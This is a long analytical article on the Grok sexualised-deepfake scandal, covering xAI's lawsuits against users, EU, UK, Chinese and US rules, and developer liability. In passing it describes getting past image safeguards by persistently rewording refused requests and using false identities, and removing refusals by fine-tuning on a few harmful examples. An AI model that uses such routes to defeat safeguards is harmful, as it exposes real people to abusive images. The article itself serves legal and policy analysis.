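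*The New York Times* made a separate estimate, which is in the records of the U.S. House of Representatives (2026). It had two AI models examine 525,000 pictures that Grok posted in the first week of January, and checked a selection by hand. From this, it estimated that at least 41% of Grok's pictures, or 1.8 million, were sexualised pictures of women. This is lower than the campaign group's figure partly because it leaves out men and children. By both estimates, sexualised pictures were a large part of what people used Grok's image tools for.

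### xAI's case against its users

xAI blames the users, and has set out its argument most fully in court. On 14 July 2026 it sued Terry Harwood, a 67-year-old man in South Carolina whom police had arrested in February on charges of sexually exploiting minors. Engadget reports that, according to xAI, he uploaded ordinary photographs of adults and children to two accounts between 8 December 2025 and 18 February 2026, and asked Grok to make them sexual. He has not publicly responded to the suit.

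xAI says its safeguards worked as intended at first. Grok refused Harwood's requests on "numerous occasions", and he kept altering them until some succeeded. The Next Web's *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* quotes the company's further claim that he opened accounts "using false identities" and wrote misleading prompts to get round the safeguards. In xAI's words, Grok is a "neutral tool, subject to user control". The company wants damages, a permanent ban on Harwood and an order making him pay its costs if his alleged victims sue it.

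In August xAI also sued an Arkansas photographer. Police had arrested him on 10 June and reportedly found about 1,700 abuse images and videos on his phone, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1619* (2026). He allegedly gave Grok photographs of a 10-year-old client and other children. xAI's position is that he bears full legal responsibility for what he asked Grok to make, according to gen-ai.news' *xAI Sues Photographer, Blaming Him for Sexual Images Created With Grok* (2026). The child's family has sued xAI and X. The database dates the incident to 22 April, three months after X's restrictions, so if the allegations are true, those restrictions did not prevent this misuse either.

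To show that it enforces its rules, xAI says that in 2026 it had suspended 52,222 accounts and sent 73,604 reports to NCMEC, leading to at least 244 arrests. *Musk's xAI sues Grok user over sexualized 'deepfakes'* (Brittain, 2026) quotes these figures from the Harwood complaint. That is about one arrest for every 300 reports, which isn't necessarily a bad rate, because investigations take months and several reports can concern one person. But the totals don't separate requests that Grok blocked from pictures it made, so we can't tell from them how well the safeguards worked. The plaintiffs' lawyers in the class action over a third-party app also say that most of xAI's reports were useless to the police.

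The Harwood complaint describes a real limit of filtering, since persistent rewording can eventually get past any imperfect filter. But it also makes Grok sound less neutral than xAI claims, because Grok refuses some requests under rules that xAI chose. Tech Brew points to the lack of evidence that Harwood hacked anything, unlike the group that stole access to Microsoft's service. By xAI's own account, he typed requests into the product as any customer would.

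### What the critics say xAI chose

Many of the lawsuits concern the product's design rather than particular pictures that a filter missed. The Star's *Child abuse victim sues Musk's xAI over AI-generated images* (2026) describes a complaint, filed on 26 August, which alleges that xAI designed Grok to turn photographs of identifiable people into sexual content and then published the results directly on X. The plaintiff says that Grok generated new abusive material from decades-old pictures of her own abuse. Hash matching, the most reliable check available, could have caught those old pictures if they were already in a catalogue of known CSAM.

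Another complaint, filed in January, alleges that xAI didn't filter sexual and abusive material out of its training data as Google and OpenAI do, according to Bloomberg Government's *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit*. The plaintiff argues that Grok couldn't have made the deepfakes if xAI had done so. This overstates what filtering can do. Stable Diffusion's history shows that filtering training data reduces sexual output, but that a model can still learn a good deal about bodies. OpenClassActions' *Class Action Filed Against xAI*, a summary of the same complaint, lists other safeguards that xAI allegedly failed to use properly, including checks on requests and finished pictures. It also says that Grok's published system prompt placed "no restrictions on adult sexual content".

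xAI could lawfully choose to allow sexual pictures of adults, and plenty of users want them. But the choice made filtering much harder, because the right answer then depended on whether the person was real, adult and willing. With image editing, xAI could have avoided most of this difficulty, because a user who supplies a photograph has usually supplied a real person. The company could have kept Spicy Mode for invented adults and refused to sexualise any uploaded or posted photograph. That would have inconvenienced someone who wanted a bikini picture of themselves, as Musk did, but it would have spared Grok from having to guess about consent.

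xAI's written rules already took this approach. The acceptable-use policy that it quotes against Harwood prohibits "undressing or nudifying real persons", with no exception for people who consent, as Techdirt's longer extract from the complaint shows. So the product was more permissive than the policy.

Posting the pictures publicly was a separate choice. Grok could have sent each edited picture only to the user who asked for it, which would not have required a classifier. The user could still have shared it, but only deliberately and under their own name or account. Instead, the people in the pictures often found them on X, where their friends and employers could see them too. The January plaintiff says her picture stayed up for three days while she tried to get it removed, and that she missed work because of it.

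Once someone had identified a picture, removing it didn't require a better classifier either. Holyrood reports that on 15 January, 29 of the 101 sexualised pictures of children in the campaign group's sample were still publicly available on X. If the sample was typical, about 6,700 such pictures were still available overall, at least a week after Grok made them.

xAI also seems to have put few people on the problem. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, cites reporting by *The Washington Post* that Grok's safety team consisted of two or three people for most of 2025. One estimate puts Grok's monthly users at 83.5 million by the end of that year. Vergnolle, a legal scholar, concludes that xAI's guardrails "were removed, or never built" for the sake of speed, edginess and market value. The staffing figure supports the charge of neglect better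 than it supports a particular motive.

There is little evidence for critics' further claim that comparable products refused such requests more often. The Wyoming plaintiff in the class action alleges that her stepfather chose Grok because it was less restrictive than other models, but one man's choice doesn't show how often each product refused. Researchers later got OpenAI's and Google's generators to produce nude pictures too, so those companies' safeguards were also incomplete. A fair test would give each product the same photographs of consenting adults with the same requests, and count the refusals. This would avoid the legal danger of testing for CSAM, though it would be weaker evidence of how the products treat pictures of children.

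Researchers can't reliably compare how many pictures Grok and other chatbots produced, because the others mostly deliver pictures in private, where researchers can't count them. The clearest difference was that Grok could edit a stranger's photograph where it was posted and publish the result to everyone.

### Where the investigations stand

The European Commission opened a formal investigation of X on 26 January 2026 under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. According to the Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), the investigation mainly concerns whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok's functions to its platform, and whether it sent the Commission a special risk assessment before introducing functions that critically affected those risks.

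Both questions concern what X did before anyone typed a request, so the company can't answer them simply by showing that some users were determined to break the rules. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok as a risk, and that one classed the spread of CSAM as a "low risk item". She argues that Grok is either part of X or a related system, so X should have included it. The annual reports don't show whether X sent a separate assessment, but the Commission can check. The Commission had not announced a decision when Vergnolle wrote on 3 December, more than ten months after it opened the case.

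In Britain, Ofcom contacted X on 5 January and opened its investigation a week later. The case was still open when Ofcom last updated *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026) on 14 October, but Ofcom had narrowed it to X's duties to protect people from illegal content, including intimate image abuse and CSAM.

Ofcom found that, in some circumstances, accounts without proof of age could still open age-restricted material on X. The fault wasn't directly related to the reports about Grok, and X fixed it immediately once Ofcom raised it. Ofcom then set aside the part of its investigation about protecting children from pornography and made no finding on whether X had broken its duties in that area.

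Ofcom has not issued a provisional notice, in which it would set out what it thinks X did wrong. X could then reply before any final decision. Ofcom promised another update before the end of 2026. It can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and in the most serious cases it can ask a court to have the site blocked. The investigation concerns X as a platform where people share content, and Ofcom explained in February that the Online Safety Act has limits in how it applies to AI chatbots. A finding against X might therefore have little bearing on the standalone Grok app.

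Other authorities moved faster or on different grounds. California and Ireland's Data Protection Commission opened inquiries. Prosecutors in Paris are also investigating, but Musk has declined to cooperate. Malaysia and Indonesia banned Grok, and Apple privately threatened in January to remove it from the App Store, The Next Web reports. Apple didn't need to prove that anyone had broken the law, and losing access to iPhone users would have badly hurt xAI's business.

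### What filtering could not have prevented

A few words and a picture were enough to make the images, Vergnolle writes. Most of those posted publicly did not come from skilled attackers. If xAI had applied its own policy from the start, using a filter that caught 95% of the sexualised pictures in the campaign group's estimate, about 150,000 would have got through in those 11 days instead of three million, and about 1,200 of children instead of 23,000. This assumes that users would have made the same requests and not tried again.

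A filter that caught 95% of the pictures of children would still have let through about 1,200. That would be a terrible result, and it would reflect a real limit of filtering, including the difficulty of judging age. But that limit doesn't explain the other 22,000 or so, which the filter would have caught. The 95% is an assumption, and some users would have tried again, but even a filter that caught only half would have prevented more than 11,000 pictures. X also had cruder options that didn't depend on accuracy, such as keeping the editing feature off until it had tested it. It announced both of its main restrictions within 17 days of the surge, which suggests it could have introduced at least part of them before launch.

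Harwood's alleged conduct is much harder to prevent with a filter alone. If a filter has a 95% chance of catching each reworded request, and the attempts are independent, someone who makes 20 attempts has a 64% chance of getting at least one picture. xAI could have limited the attempts, though. If it locked an account after three refused requests to sexualise a photograph of a child, the chance would fall to 14%. A second account under a false name would raise it to about 26%. Someone would have to review the locked accounts, because a parent editing beach photographs might also be locked out.

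A patient user with many false identities could still eventually succeed. xAI could slow such a user down by checking identities or requiring payment before anyone edits a photograph of a person, but honest users would lose some privacy, and people can steal identities and payment cards. xAI also could not stop someone from editing the same photograph with a downloaded model that has no filter.

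## What does the law now require of developers?

xAI calls Grok a "neutral tool" and blames the people who misuse it. How far this helps in court depends on what the law required of xAI in the first place. Some laws demand a result, so a developer breaks them whenever its model produces something prohibited. Others demand a reasonable effort, so a developer with good safeguards has complied even if something gets through. Others ask nothing of the developer until the material is already online.

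| Law | What it demands of a general-purpose developer |
|---|---|
| EU ban on AI systems for intimate images and CSAM | Effort: reasonable and adequate safeguards |
| Rest of the EU's AI Act | Neither, for most unlawful output; effort against large-scale risks from the most powerful models |
| UK offence covering CSAM generators | Neither, unless someone makes or adapts the tool for CSAM |
| UK Online Safety Act | Effort, from the services it covers |
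| China's rules on generative AI | A result, though the testing standard tolerates some errors |
| US Take It Down Act | Neither, before publication; platforms must then remove images within 48 hours |

### The European Union

In June 2023 the European Parliament voted for a version of the AI Act that would have required developers of generative models to build in "adequate safeguards against the generation of content in breach of Union law". The safeguards would have had to match the generally acknowledged state of the art and respect freedom of expression. The duty covered every kind of unlawful output, from defamation to CSAM.

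It was dropped in later negotiations. The final AI Act of 2024 requires developers of general-purpose models to document how the models work, give information to companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. These duties do not require a developer to stop its chatbot from defaming someone.

Developers of the most powerful models must also test them against attacks, report serious incidents, and assess and reduce "systemic" risks. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The European Commission counts risks to fundamental rights as systemic, so large numbers of fabricated nude pictures might qualify, but a single picture presumably would not.

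A company that modifies another developer's model can take on some of these duties. WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) explains that this may happen when the company significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's rough guide is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model.

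However, the computing power used to modify a model is a poor measure of how far its safeguards have been weakened. Training on ten harmful examples was enough to remove most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals. The one-third threshold is only indicative, so the Commission could still decide that a model without refusals has changed significantly. But a small company that weakens a model's refusals by accident will almost certainly stay below the threshold, and may never realize that its change could count as significant.

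In 2026 the EU revived a narrow version of the Parliament's idea in a law meant mainly to simplify the AI Act. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the Commission's original proposal contained no ban on sexual deepfakes. The Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, both added one in March, two months after the Grok scandal. The European Parliament's *AI Act* records a final vote of 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions. The law entered into force on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). But the new bans apply only from 2 December 2026, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), which is too recent for any court to have interpreted them.

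One ban covers CSAM, and the other covers realistic images, video and audio that show an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexually explicit activity without that person's consent. The introductory recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explain how both apply to a "provider", the company that puts an AI system on the market. A provider may not offer a system intended for making such material. If a system has another purpose, the bans apply only when prohibited output is "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the provider lacks "reasonable and adequate technical safety measures and other safeguards".

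Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. Providers must account for foreseeable ways around them that need no significant technical modification. These surely include rewording a refused request, but probably not retraining a model at home. Providers must also correct misuse that they observe or that people report. Mindgard suspected that OpenAI's repair was narrow, and a repair that narrow would be hard to defend under this rule if the pictures showed identifiable people.

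The recitals don't specify how small the remaining likelihood must be. A regulator could compare a product with its competitors, since the test refers to the state of the art, but companies publish few comparable miss rates for sexual images.

The regulation requires a product intended for intimate images of real people to have a reliable way to collect and prove the consent of the person shown. In the film-poster example, the designer could supply the actor's consent, but the actor's former boyfriend could not.

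Much of what people made with Grok would fall outside the ban on intimate images, because the ban doesn't cover pictures in which the intimate parts stay hidden. An app that only puts strangers in bikinis could therefore remain lawful under this rule. The EU says it drew the ban narrowly to protect freedom of expression. Other laws, such as privacy laws, may still protect the people pictured.

Under the AI Act, a "deployer" is someone who uses an AI system professionally. A deployer breaks the new rule only by using a system in order to make prohibited material, so an accidental output doesn't count. Someone who uses a system privately is not a deployer, so the former boyfriend would have to answer under criminal law instead. The maker of an undressing app is the provider of that app, even if it rents the model from another company.

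Under the recitals, the measures a provider must take after a safeguard fails depend partly on how it released the system. This seems to reflect the fact that a developer can't recall downloaded copies of published weights. But the recitals also list data cleaning and refusal training among the possible safeguards, and a developer can do both before release. It is less clear how the ban applies to someone who publishes only a model's weights, because the ban covers AI "systems" and under the AI Act a model is one component of a system.

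A breach can cost a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Cuatrecasas reports that the Commission's AI Office will supervise systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, and systems built into the largest online platforms. Grok on X appears to fit both descriptions.

These fines don't compensate the person in the picture. The Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive, and Jahangir (2026) discusses the resulting gaps with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* A revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026. It compensates people for injuries, including medically recognised psychological harm, but not for every kind of humiliation.

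### Britain

The new British offence covering image generators depends on the tool's purpose. Under the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, the tool must be "made or adapted for use for creating, or facilitating the creation of" child sexual abuse images. A general image generator that sometimes produces such an image doesn't obviously fit this description, however weak its filter. The Act covers programs, electronic information and services, so a LoRA trained on abuse images does fit.

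If a company commits the offence, anyone who runs it, such as a director, is also guilty if they consented to the offence or deliberately ignored it. Someone who merely possesses or supplies a tool has a defence if they prove that they neither knew nor had cause to suspect what it was.

A website that stores users' files is not liable for hosting such a tool if it didn't know that the file was one and removes it promptly after finding out. This is fair to a site with hundreds of thousands of uploads. But on its own, the rule gives the site little reason to screen uploads, because without screening it will rarely learn that a file is such a tool.

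Osborne Clarke's *Online Safety* describes a similar new offence for tools that make intimate images, and a duty on platforms to remove such images within 48 hours. UKTN (2026) reports that platforms must also remove copies of the same image.

The Online Safety Act 2023 requires more of general services, but Parliament wrote it mainly for social media and search engines. A service on which users share material must take proportionate measures to prevent people from encountering the most serious kinds of illegal content, and have systems to take it down quickly. A service can meet these duties even if some illegal content gets through. The Act clearly applies to X, because other users can see what Grok makes there.

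The Act can apply to a chatbot that answers one person in private if the chatbot searches several websites, lets users share what they make with one another or publishes pornography. A chatbot that does none of these things could fall outside the Act even if it produced something illegal.

The day after the Crime and Policing Act passed, UKTN reported that the Act closes this gap by requiring AI chatbots, including Grok, to protect users from illegal content. Only some of the Act came into force in June, so it is safer to read the report as describing where British law is going than as proof that every chatbot already has this duty.

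### China

China's Interim Measures of 2023 make the company that offers a generative service responsible for its content, as a producer of online information. They also prohibit a long list of content. A provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating and spreading it, remove it, correct the model and report the matter to the authorities. The Measures apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, so a laboratory that keeps a model to itself does not have these duties.

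Conventus Law's *The Basic Requirements for the Security of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* describes an earlier draft of the national testing standard as a supporting document for the Measures. The final version, the Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), took effect on 1 November 2025. Formally it is a recommended standard, but the authorities use it when services register. It sets these pass marks:

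| Test | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable answers to risky questions | 1,000 questions | At least 90% |
| Refusal of questions that the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% |
| Refusal of questions that the model should answer | 300 questions | At most 5% |
| Acceptable training data, checked by people | 4,000 items of each type | At least 96% |
| Acceptable training data, checked by software | 10% of each type | At least 98% |

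Under China's test, an acceptable answer avoids 31 kinds of risk. These include pornography, defamation and copyright infringement, as well as inciting people to overthrow the socialist system and harming the national image. The test therefore screens for politically censored content as much as for criminal content.

The 90% figure applies to questions that testers choose to try to provoke a bad answer. Most real users ask about everyday things such as homework or dinner, so the figure doesn't mean that China accepts one prohibited answer in every ten that ordinary people receive. The Measures still apply if a provider passes the test and its service later produces something illegal.

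The limit on wrongful refusals is a good idea, because a provider could otherwise pass by having its model refuse anything difficult. The test questions for this limit must cover subjects such as China's political system, history and ethnic groups, as well as gender and health. A model therefore can't pass by refusing to discuss Chinese politics, but its answers must still avoid the forbidden content.

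But an average can conceal a complete failure on one subject. The collection of questions that a model should refuse must contain at least 500, with at least 20 on each of 17 kinds of risk. Suppose a model answers all 20 questions of one kind and refuses the other 480. Its refusal rate is

480 / 500 = 96%

so it would pass a test that used the whole collection. Violence, obscenity and pornography together form just one of the 17 kinds. A separate pass mark for each kind would prevent this.

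Luck also affects the result a good deal when developers use the smallest permitted sample. With 300 questions, a model that really refuses 93% of what it should refuse has about a one in ten chance of reaching 95%. The tests use prepared questions, so they are a poor measure of how well a model resists a skilled attacker who adjusts each attempt after the last one fails.

The standard also requires safeguards beyond the model itself. Providers must check users' inputs and suspend service to anyone who repeatedly enters illegal material. They must update their list of at least 10,000 forbidden keywords weekly and their test questions monthly. The translators at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology question how enforceable the stricter requirements are, because Chinese companies compete fiercely and release new models quickly.

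### The United States

The main federal law on fabricated intimate images is the Take It Down Act, enacted on 19 May 2025, according to Steptoe (2026). The act makes it a crime to knowingly publish such images of a real person without consent, subject to certain conditions, or to threaten to publish them. Since 19 May 2026, platforms have also had to remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces this removal duty.

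The Act doesn't require a developer to prevent anyone from making the image. The removal duty applies mainly to sites and apps where users post material for others, so it covers X but probably not a private chatbot. One of the women suing xAI says X took three days to remove a picture in January 2026. A delay that long could now break the law. Someone who made the same picture in a private chat and never published it would not have committed this offence.

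A victim can still sue the developer under older laws, such as those on negligence, defective products or defamation. The developer may then rely on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, which prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that somebody else provided. This is why a person defamed in a Facebook post can usually sue its author but not Facebook.

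It is unsettled whether a generative model's output comes from "somebody else". Under the statute, information can have several providers, including anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of it. When a user asks for a fake nude, the user provides the idea and perhaps a photograph, and the model generates the body. On an ordinary reading of those words, the developer's system has created at least part of the picture.

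Developers can argue that they keep their immunity because they only provide neutral tools. In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), a federal appeals court held that a website loses its immunity if it contributes materially to what makes the content unlawful, but not if users misuse neutral tools it offers. xAI's description of Grok uses similar language, whether or not the company intended the similarity. The argument seems strongest when a chatbot only improves the wording of a user's own libel, and weakest when it answers an innocent question by making up a crime.

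At a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that AI-generated content might fall outside Section 230's protection, though the Court didn't decide the point. The law's original sponsors, Ron Wyden and Christopher Cox, have said that it shouldn't cover generative AI. In any case, Section 230 gives no protection against federal criminal charges or most copyright claims.

Congress is considering several bills, but none is law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three that would each set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies and require models to meet government standards,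 though most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

The SAFE AI Act would also hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. This provision seems aimed at autonomous agents, such as a model that breaks into another company's computers. It is less clear that it would help the victim of a fabricated nude, because in that case the model did what its user intended. According to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), the bill would add civil penalties and let states adopt stronger protections.

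Another proposal, Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act, would make it easier for third parties to sue developers whose agents cause harm, Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that a Senate draft from September would impose a duty of care, a requirement to make reasonable efforts, but would also override state AI laws. The three bills that Hashim and colleagues compare would leave stronger state laws in place.

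### Whose output is it?

While legislators debate new duties, courts have had to apply old laws to generative models. In three cases decided in 2025, the developer argued that the user was at least partly responsible for what happened.

A Munich court gave the clearest answer in November, in *GEMA v OpenAI*. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters, showed that ChatGPT would reproduce the lyrics of nine well-known German songs, largely word for word, in response to simple requests. OpenAI argued that its models don't store particular texts, and that users should be responsible for the outputs because their prompts produce them.

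The regional court rejected both arguments. It found that the models contained the lyrics in reproducible form, which made the models themselves infringing copies. It also held OpenAI responsible for the outputs, because OpenAI had chosen the training data and had designed and run the models, while the users had typed only simple requests. In the court's view, the model had determined what the answers said. GEMA lost a separate claim that ChatGPT had violated personality rights by attributing altered lyrics to the songwriters.

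The court's reasoning is persuasive when a user asks for a song and gets it. It is less helpful when someone spends hours on a jailbreak, because that user has contributed much more than a simple request. The judgment was open to appeal when the court announced it.

A week earlier, the High Court in London had decided *Getty Images v Stability AI*. Getty, a picture agency, complained that Stability AI had trained Stable Diffusion on its photographs without permission. During the trial, Getty dropped its main claim, about training, because it lacked evidence that the training had taken place in Britain. It also dropped its claim about copied pictures in the output, partly because Stability AI had by then blocked the prompts that produced them, so even a filter added late can help a developer in court.

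Getty's remaining copyright claim was that Stable Diffusion itself was an infringing copy that Stability AI had brought into the country. The judge, Joanna Smith, rejected the claim because the model's weights didn't store any of the photographs. She was applying a different law to a different model from the Munich court, which had seen whole lyrics reproduced, so the two rulings conflict less than they appear to. In December 2025 she gave Getty permission to appeal her decision on this claim.

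Getty won a small part of its trade mark claim. Some early versions of Stable Diffusion had produced pictures with distorted Getty or iStock watermarks, which could make people think that Getty was involved. Stability AI argued that users controlled the pictures through their prompts, but hardly any user wants a watermark. Smith held that Stability AI was responsible for the watermarks because it controlled the training data and could have kept watermarked photographs out.

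The judge called her findings "historic and extremely limited in scope". For the earliest versions of the model, they covered only people who had used it through Stability AI's own website or API. The ruling therefore gives little guidance about pictures made with downloaded copies.

OpenAI did much better in *Walters v. OpenAI*, which a Georgia state court decided in May 2025. The journalist Frederick Riehl had given ChatGPT a link to a lawsuit and asked for a summary. ChatGPT first replied that it couldn't open links, but then produced a summary. The summary falsely stated that the suit accused the radio host Mark Walters of embezzling money from a gun-rights group. Riehl found within about an hour and a half that this was untrue, and never published it.

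OpenAI relied heavily on what Riehl knew, which is a milder form of blaming the user. He had seen warnings that ChatGPT could be wrong, and he knew from experience that it sometimes invented things. The judge agreed that a reasonable reader in his position wouldn't have taken the summary as fact. She also found that Walters had suffered no harm for which he could recover damages. OpenAI didn't rely on Section 230, so the case leaves open whether that law would have protected it.

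The judge also rejected the claim that OpenAI had been at fault. Walters argued, in effect, that it was negligent to release a chatbot that OpenAI knew would make mistakes. The judge answered that this reasoning would make OpenAI liable however careful it had been, and that Walters had not shown what a more careful company would have done differently.

These cases differ more because of the kind of law involved than because they arose in Germany, England and Georgia. A company can infringe a copyright or a trade mark without being careless, so OpenAI and Stability AI could not win just by showing that they had tried to prevent it. Defamation in Georgia requires fault, so OpenAI's warnings and efforts to reduce errors counted in its favour. This defence would be much weaker if a developer gave no warnings, or if its chatbot made a false accusation to someone who believed it.

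## Who should answer for illegal output?

Anyone writing new rules for generative models has to decide whether a developer's efforts should count in its defence, as they did for OpenAI in the Walters case but not in Munich. They also have to decide who else should answer for illegal output, either alongside the developer or in its place.

Suppose a man uses a photo-editing app to turn a colleague's holiday picture into a nude, then sends it round the office. A small company makes the app and rents its image model from a large developer. The picture is illegal where they live, and a court puts the harm to the colleague at $100,000. The story has three versions:

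- He types one plain request and gets the picture.
- The app refuses him 99 times, and his hundredth attempt works.
- He downloads an open-weight model, trains it further on pornography and makes the picture on his own computer, using a free app that runs such models.

The man is to blame in all three. People disagree about who else should answer, since his guilt doesn't rule out anyone else's.

### The user

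The simplest position is that only the man should answer, because only he wanted the picture and knew that his colleague hadn't agreed to it. xAI says much the same about Grok. In *Provider Liability for Generative AI Companies*, Miers and Philadelphia-Kossak (2023), who both then worked at the technology industry group Chamber of Progress, want future laws to hold users accountable first and to give developers an immunity like the one Section 230 gives websites.

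Miers and Philadelphia-Kossak base part of their argument on the early internet. In 1991 an American court found that CompuServe, which didn't review what people posted, was not liable for a defamatory item. In 1995 another court held that Prodigy could be liable for a user's post because it moderated its boards. These rulings gave online services a good reason not to moderate. Congress removed that risk the next year with Section 230, and Miers and Philadelphia-Kossak think developers need similar protection if they are to keep improving their safeguards. They also warn about making protection conditional, because copyright law protects websites that act on complaints, and websites have responded by removing too much.

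New companies have more to fear from lawsuits than Google does. Miers and Philadelphia-Kossak expect legal risk to scare off investors, leaving start-ups to sell themselves to larger rivals or close.

But Prodigy only displayed a post that somebody else had written, while the image model made the nude. Peter Henderson warned in Stanford HAI's *Who Is Liable When Generative AI Says Something Harmful?* (2023) that Section 230 might even discourage safety work. The more a developer trains a model to follow the developer's preferences, the less it can claim to be passing on other people's material. A new law could avoid discouraging safety work by protecting every output, but then nobody could sue a developer for leaving out an obvious, inexpensive check. If Congress protected only developers with reasonable safeguards, the rule would be much like existing negligence law.

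Henderson and his co-authors also think that the First Amendment probably protects much of what chatbots write, partly because users have a right to receive information. They rely on a 1965 case in which the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the post office hold back communist propaganda. This is a serious argument against holding developers liable for political text that someone dislikes, but it is much weaker when the output is a fake nude of a colleague.

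The colleague also needs someone who can pay. If the man has only $5,000, she can't collect more than that from him, and if he had posted the picture anonymously, she might get nothing. A rule that holds only users responsible works worst against the users who are hardest to find.

Some users break the law without meaning to. In *Whodunit?*, a 2026 article in the Arizona State Law Journal, Pearson imagines an elderly blogger who posts a scandalous story without realising that an AI system made it up. Pearson would hold users liable only if they were at least reckless, meaning that they recognised the danger and ignored it. Users would lose this protection if they were AI experts, had seen the same model do something similar before, or had deliberately chosen a tool obviously designed to be dangerous. Otherwise, liability would pass to the developer or, if a different company brought the model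 to market, to that company.

The shield wouldn't protect the man in the office, because he acted deliberately, and Pearson wouldn't hold developers liable for malicious use either. It seems too generous to the blogger. The journalist in the Walters case checked ChatGPT's story and never published it, and a blogger could also check before accusing someone of a crime. Pearson adds that a company could overcome the shield by making new users take a tutorial about the model's faults. Many people would click through the tutorial without reading it, yet it would still move liability from the company back to them.

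### The developer

The developer designed the model, earns money from it and can foresee many kinds of misuse. How much it should pay depends on whether the law holds it liable only when it was careless or for every unlawful picture the model produces.

Negligence means failing to take reasonable care. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand expressed this as a formula. Leaving out a precaution is careless if

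B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm it would prevent, and L is the size of that harm. Suppose one edit in 100,000 is an illegal nude that does $100,000 of harm, which comes to $1 per edit on average. A check that caught 95% of these pictures would prevent 95 cents of harm per edit. If it cost 1 cent to run and wrongly blocked one lawful edit in 100, at a loss of 50 cents to the user each time, it would cost 1.5 cents per edit in all. Leaving it out would plainly be careless.

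Under strict liability, the developer would have to pay for the pictures that got through even if it ran this check. These payments would come to 5 cents per edit. The developer could raise its prices, look for a better check or stop editing photographs of people. Strict liability is usually justified on the ground that a business that profits from a danger should bear its costs. An English court reasoned this way in 1880 about the owner of a traction engine whose sparks had burned a haystack.

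A negligent company may have to pay for harm that somebody else caused deliberately, if the misuse was foreseeable. But foreseeability isn't always enough. Ketan Ramakrishnan, a Yale law professor, discusses both sides in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 article for the Yale Journal on Regulation. The article cites a Florida ruling that whoever keeps anthrax must guard against someone stealing it to kill people. American courts have also ruled that car dealers needn't check whether their customers have a driving licence. Dealers can foresee some bad driving, but selling cars is an ordinary business, and anthrax is far more dangerous. Since the Grok scandal, a company that lets people edit photographs can hardly claim that requests for nudes were unforeseeable.

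Someone who sues over a product's design often has to describe a reasonable alternative that would have prevented the harm without ruining the product. The colleague can easily do this, because the developer could have blocked all requests to undress people in uploaded photographs, but Walters had no alternative design to offer. American courts haven't settled whether an AI model counts as a product, though a federal court in Florida treated Character.AI's chatbot as one in 2025.

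Ramakrishnan prefers negligence because strict liability would make developers pay when people misuse useful answers. For example, a model might teach a beginner to program so well that he later breaks into a crypto wallet. Another might explain which doses of a common medicine are safe. If developers had to pay whenever someone used that answer to harm themselves, they would make their models refuse far too often, because they would receive little of the benefit to everyone else who asked.

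Supporters of strict liability reply that governments could subsidise useful AI. Ramakrishnan argues that a general subsidy wouldn't change a developer's decision whether to answer any particular question, because refusing would still save the developer money.

This objection is convincing for medicine, where society loses a lot if chatbots won't discuss doses. It is much less convincing for nude edits of real people, since blocking them does society very little harm. A strict rule that covered only such edits, made on a company's own servers, would therefore cause little harmful over-blocking.

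Strict liability also works badly on companies that can't pay for the harm they cause. Ramakrishnan makes this point about catastrophes, but it applies to small developers too. Suppose a company worth $1 million has to choose between two designs that are equally likely to cause an accident. An accident would do $5 million of harm with the first design and $2 million with the second, which is less profitable. Either accident would bankrupt the company, so strict liability gives it no financial reason to choose the safer design. Under negligence, the safer design might save the company, because a court could find that it had been careful.

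Negligence law also has a serious gap for victims of fake nudes, because American courts award damages for purely emotional or financial harm only in narrow circumstances. The colleague might therefore lose even against a very careless company. Ramakrishnan wants courts to extend the duty of care, so that developers must take reasonable care not to release a model that does things that would be crimes or deliberate wrongs if a person did them.

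Ramakrishnan would also let a jury infer carelessness from a model's clear malfunction. In the first version of the story, the colleague could then show the jury one plain request and the resulting picture, without having to find out how the developer tested its filter.

### Does limited control excuse the developer?

Developers may be responsible for what their models produce even though they can't fully control it. Under strict liability, lack of control is no defense, because the victim doesn't have to show that anybody could have prevented the harm.

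Under negligence law, developers' limited control can excuse them for pictures that get through despite reasonable safeguards, but not for pictures that an ordinary check would have stopped. The proofs that some filters must fail don't change this, because the law requires only reasonable care.

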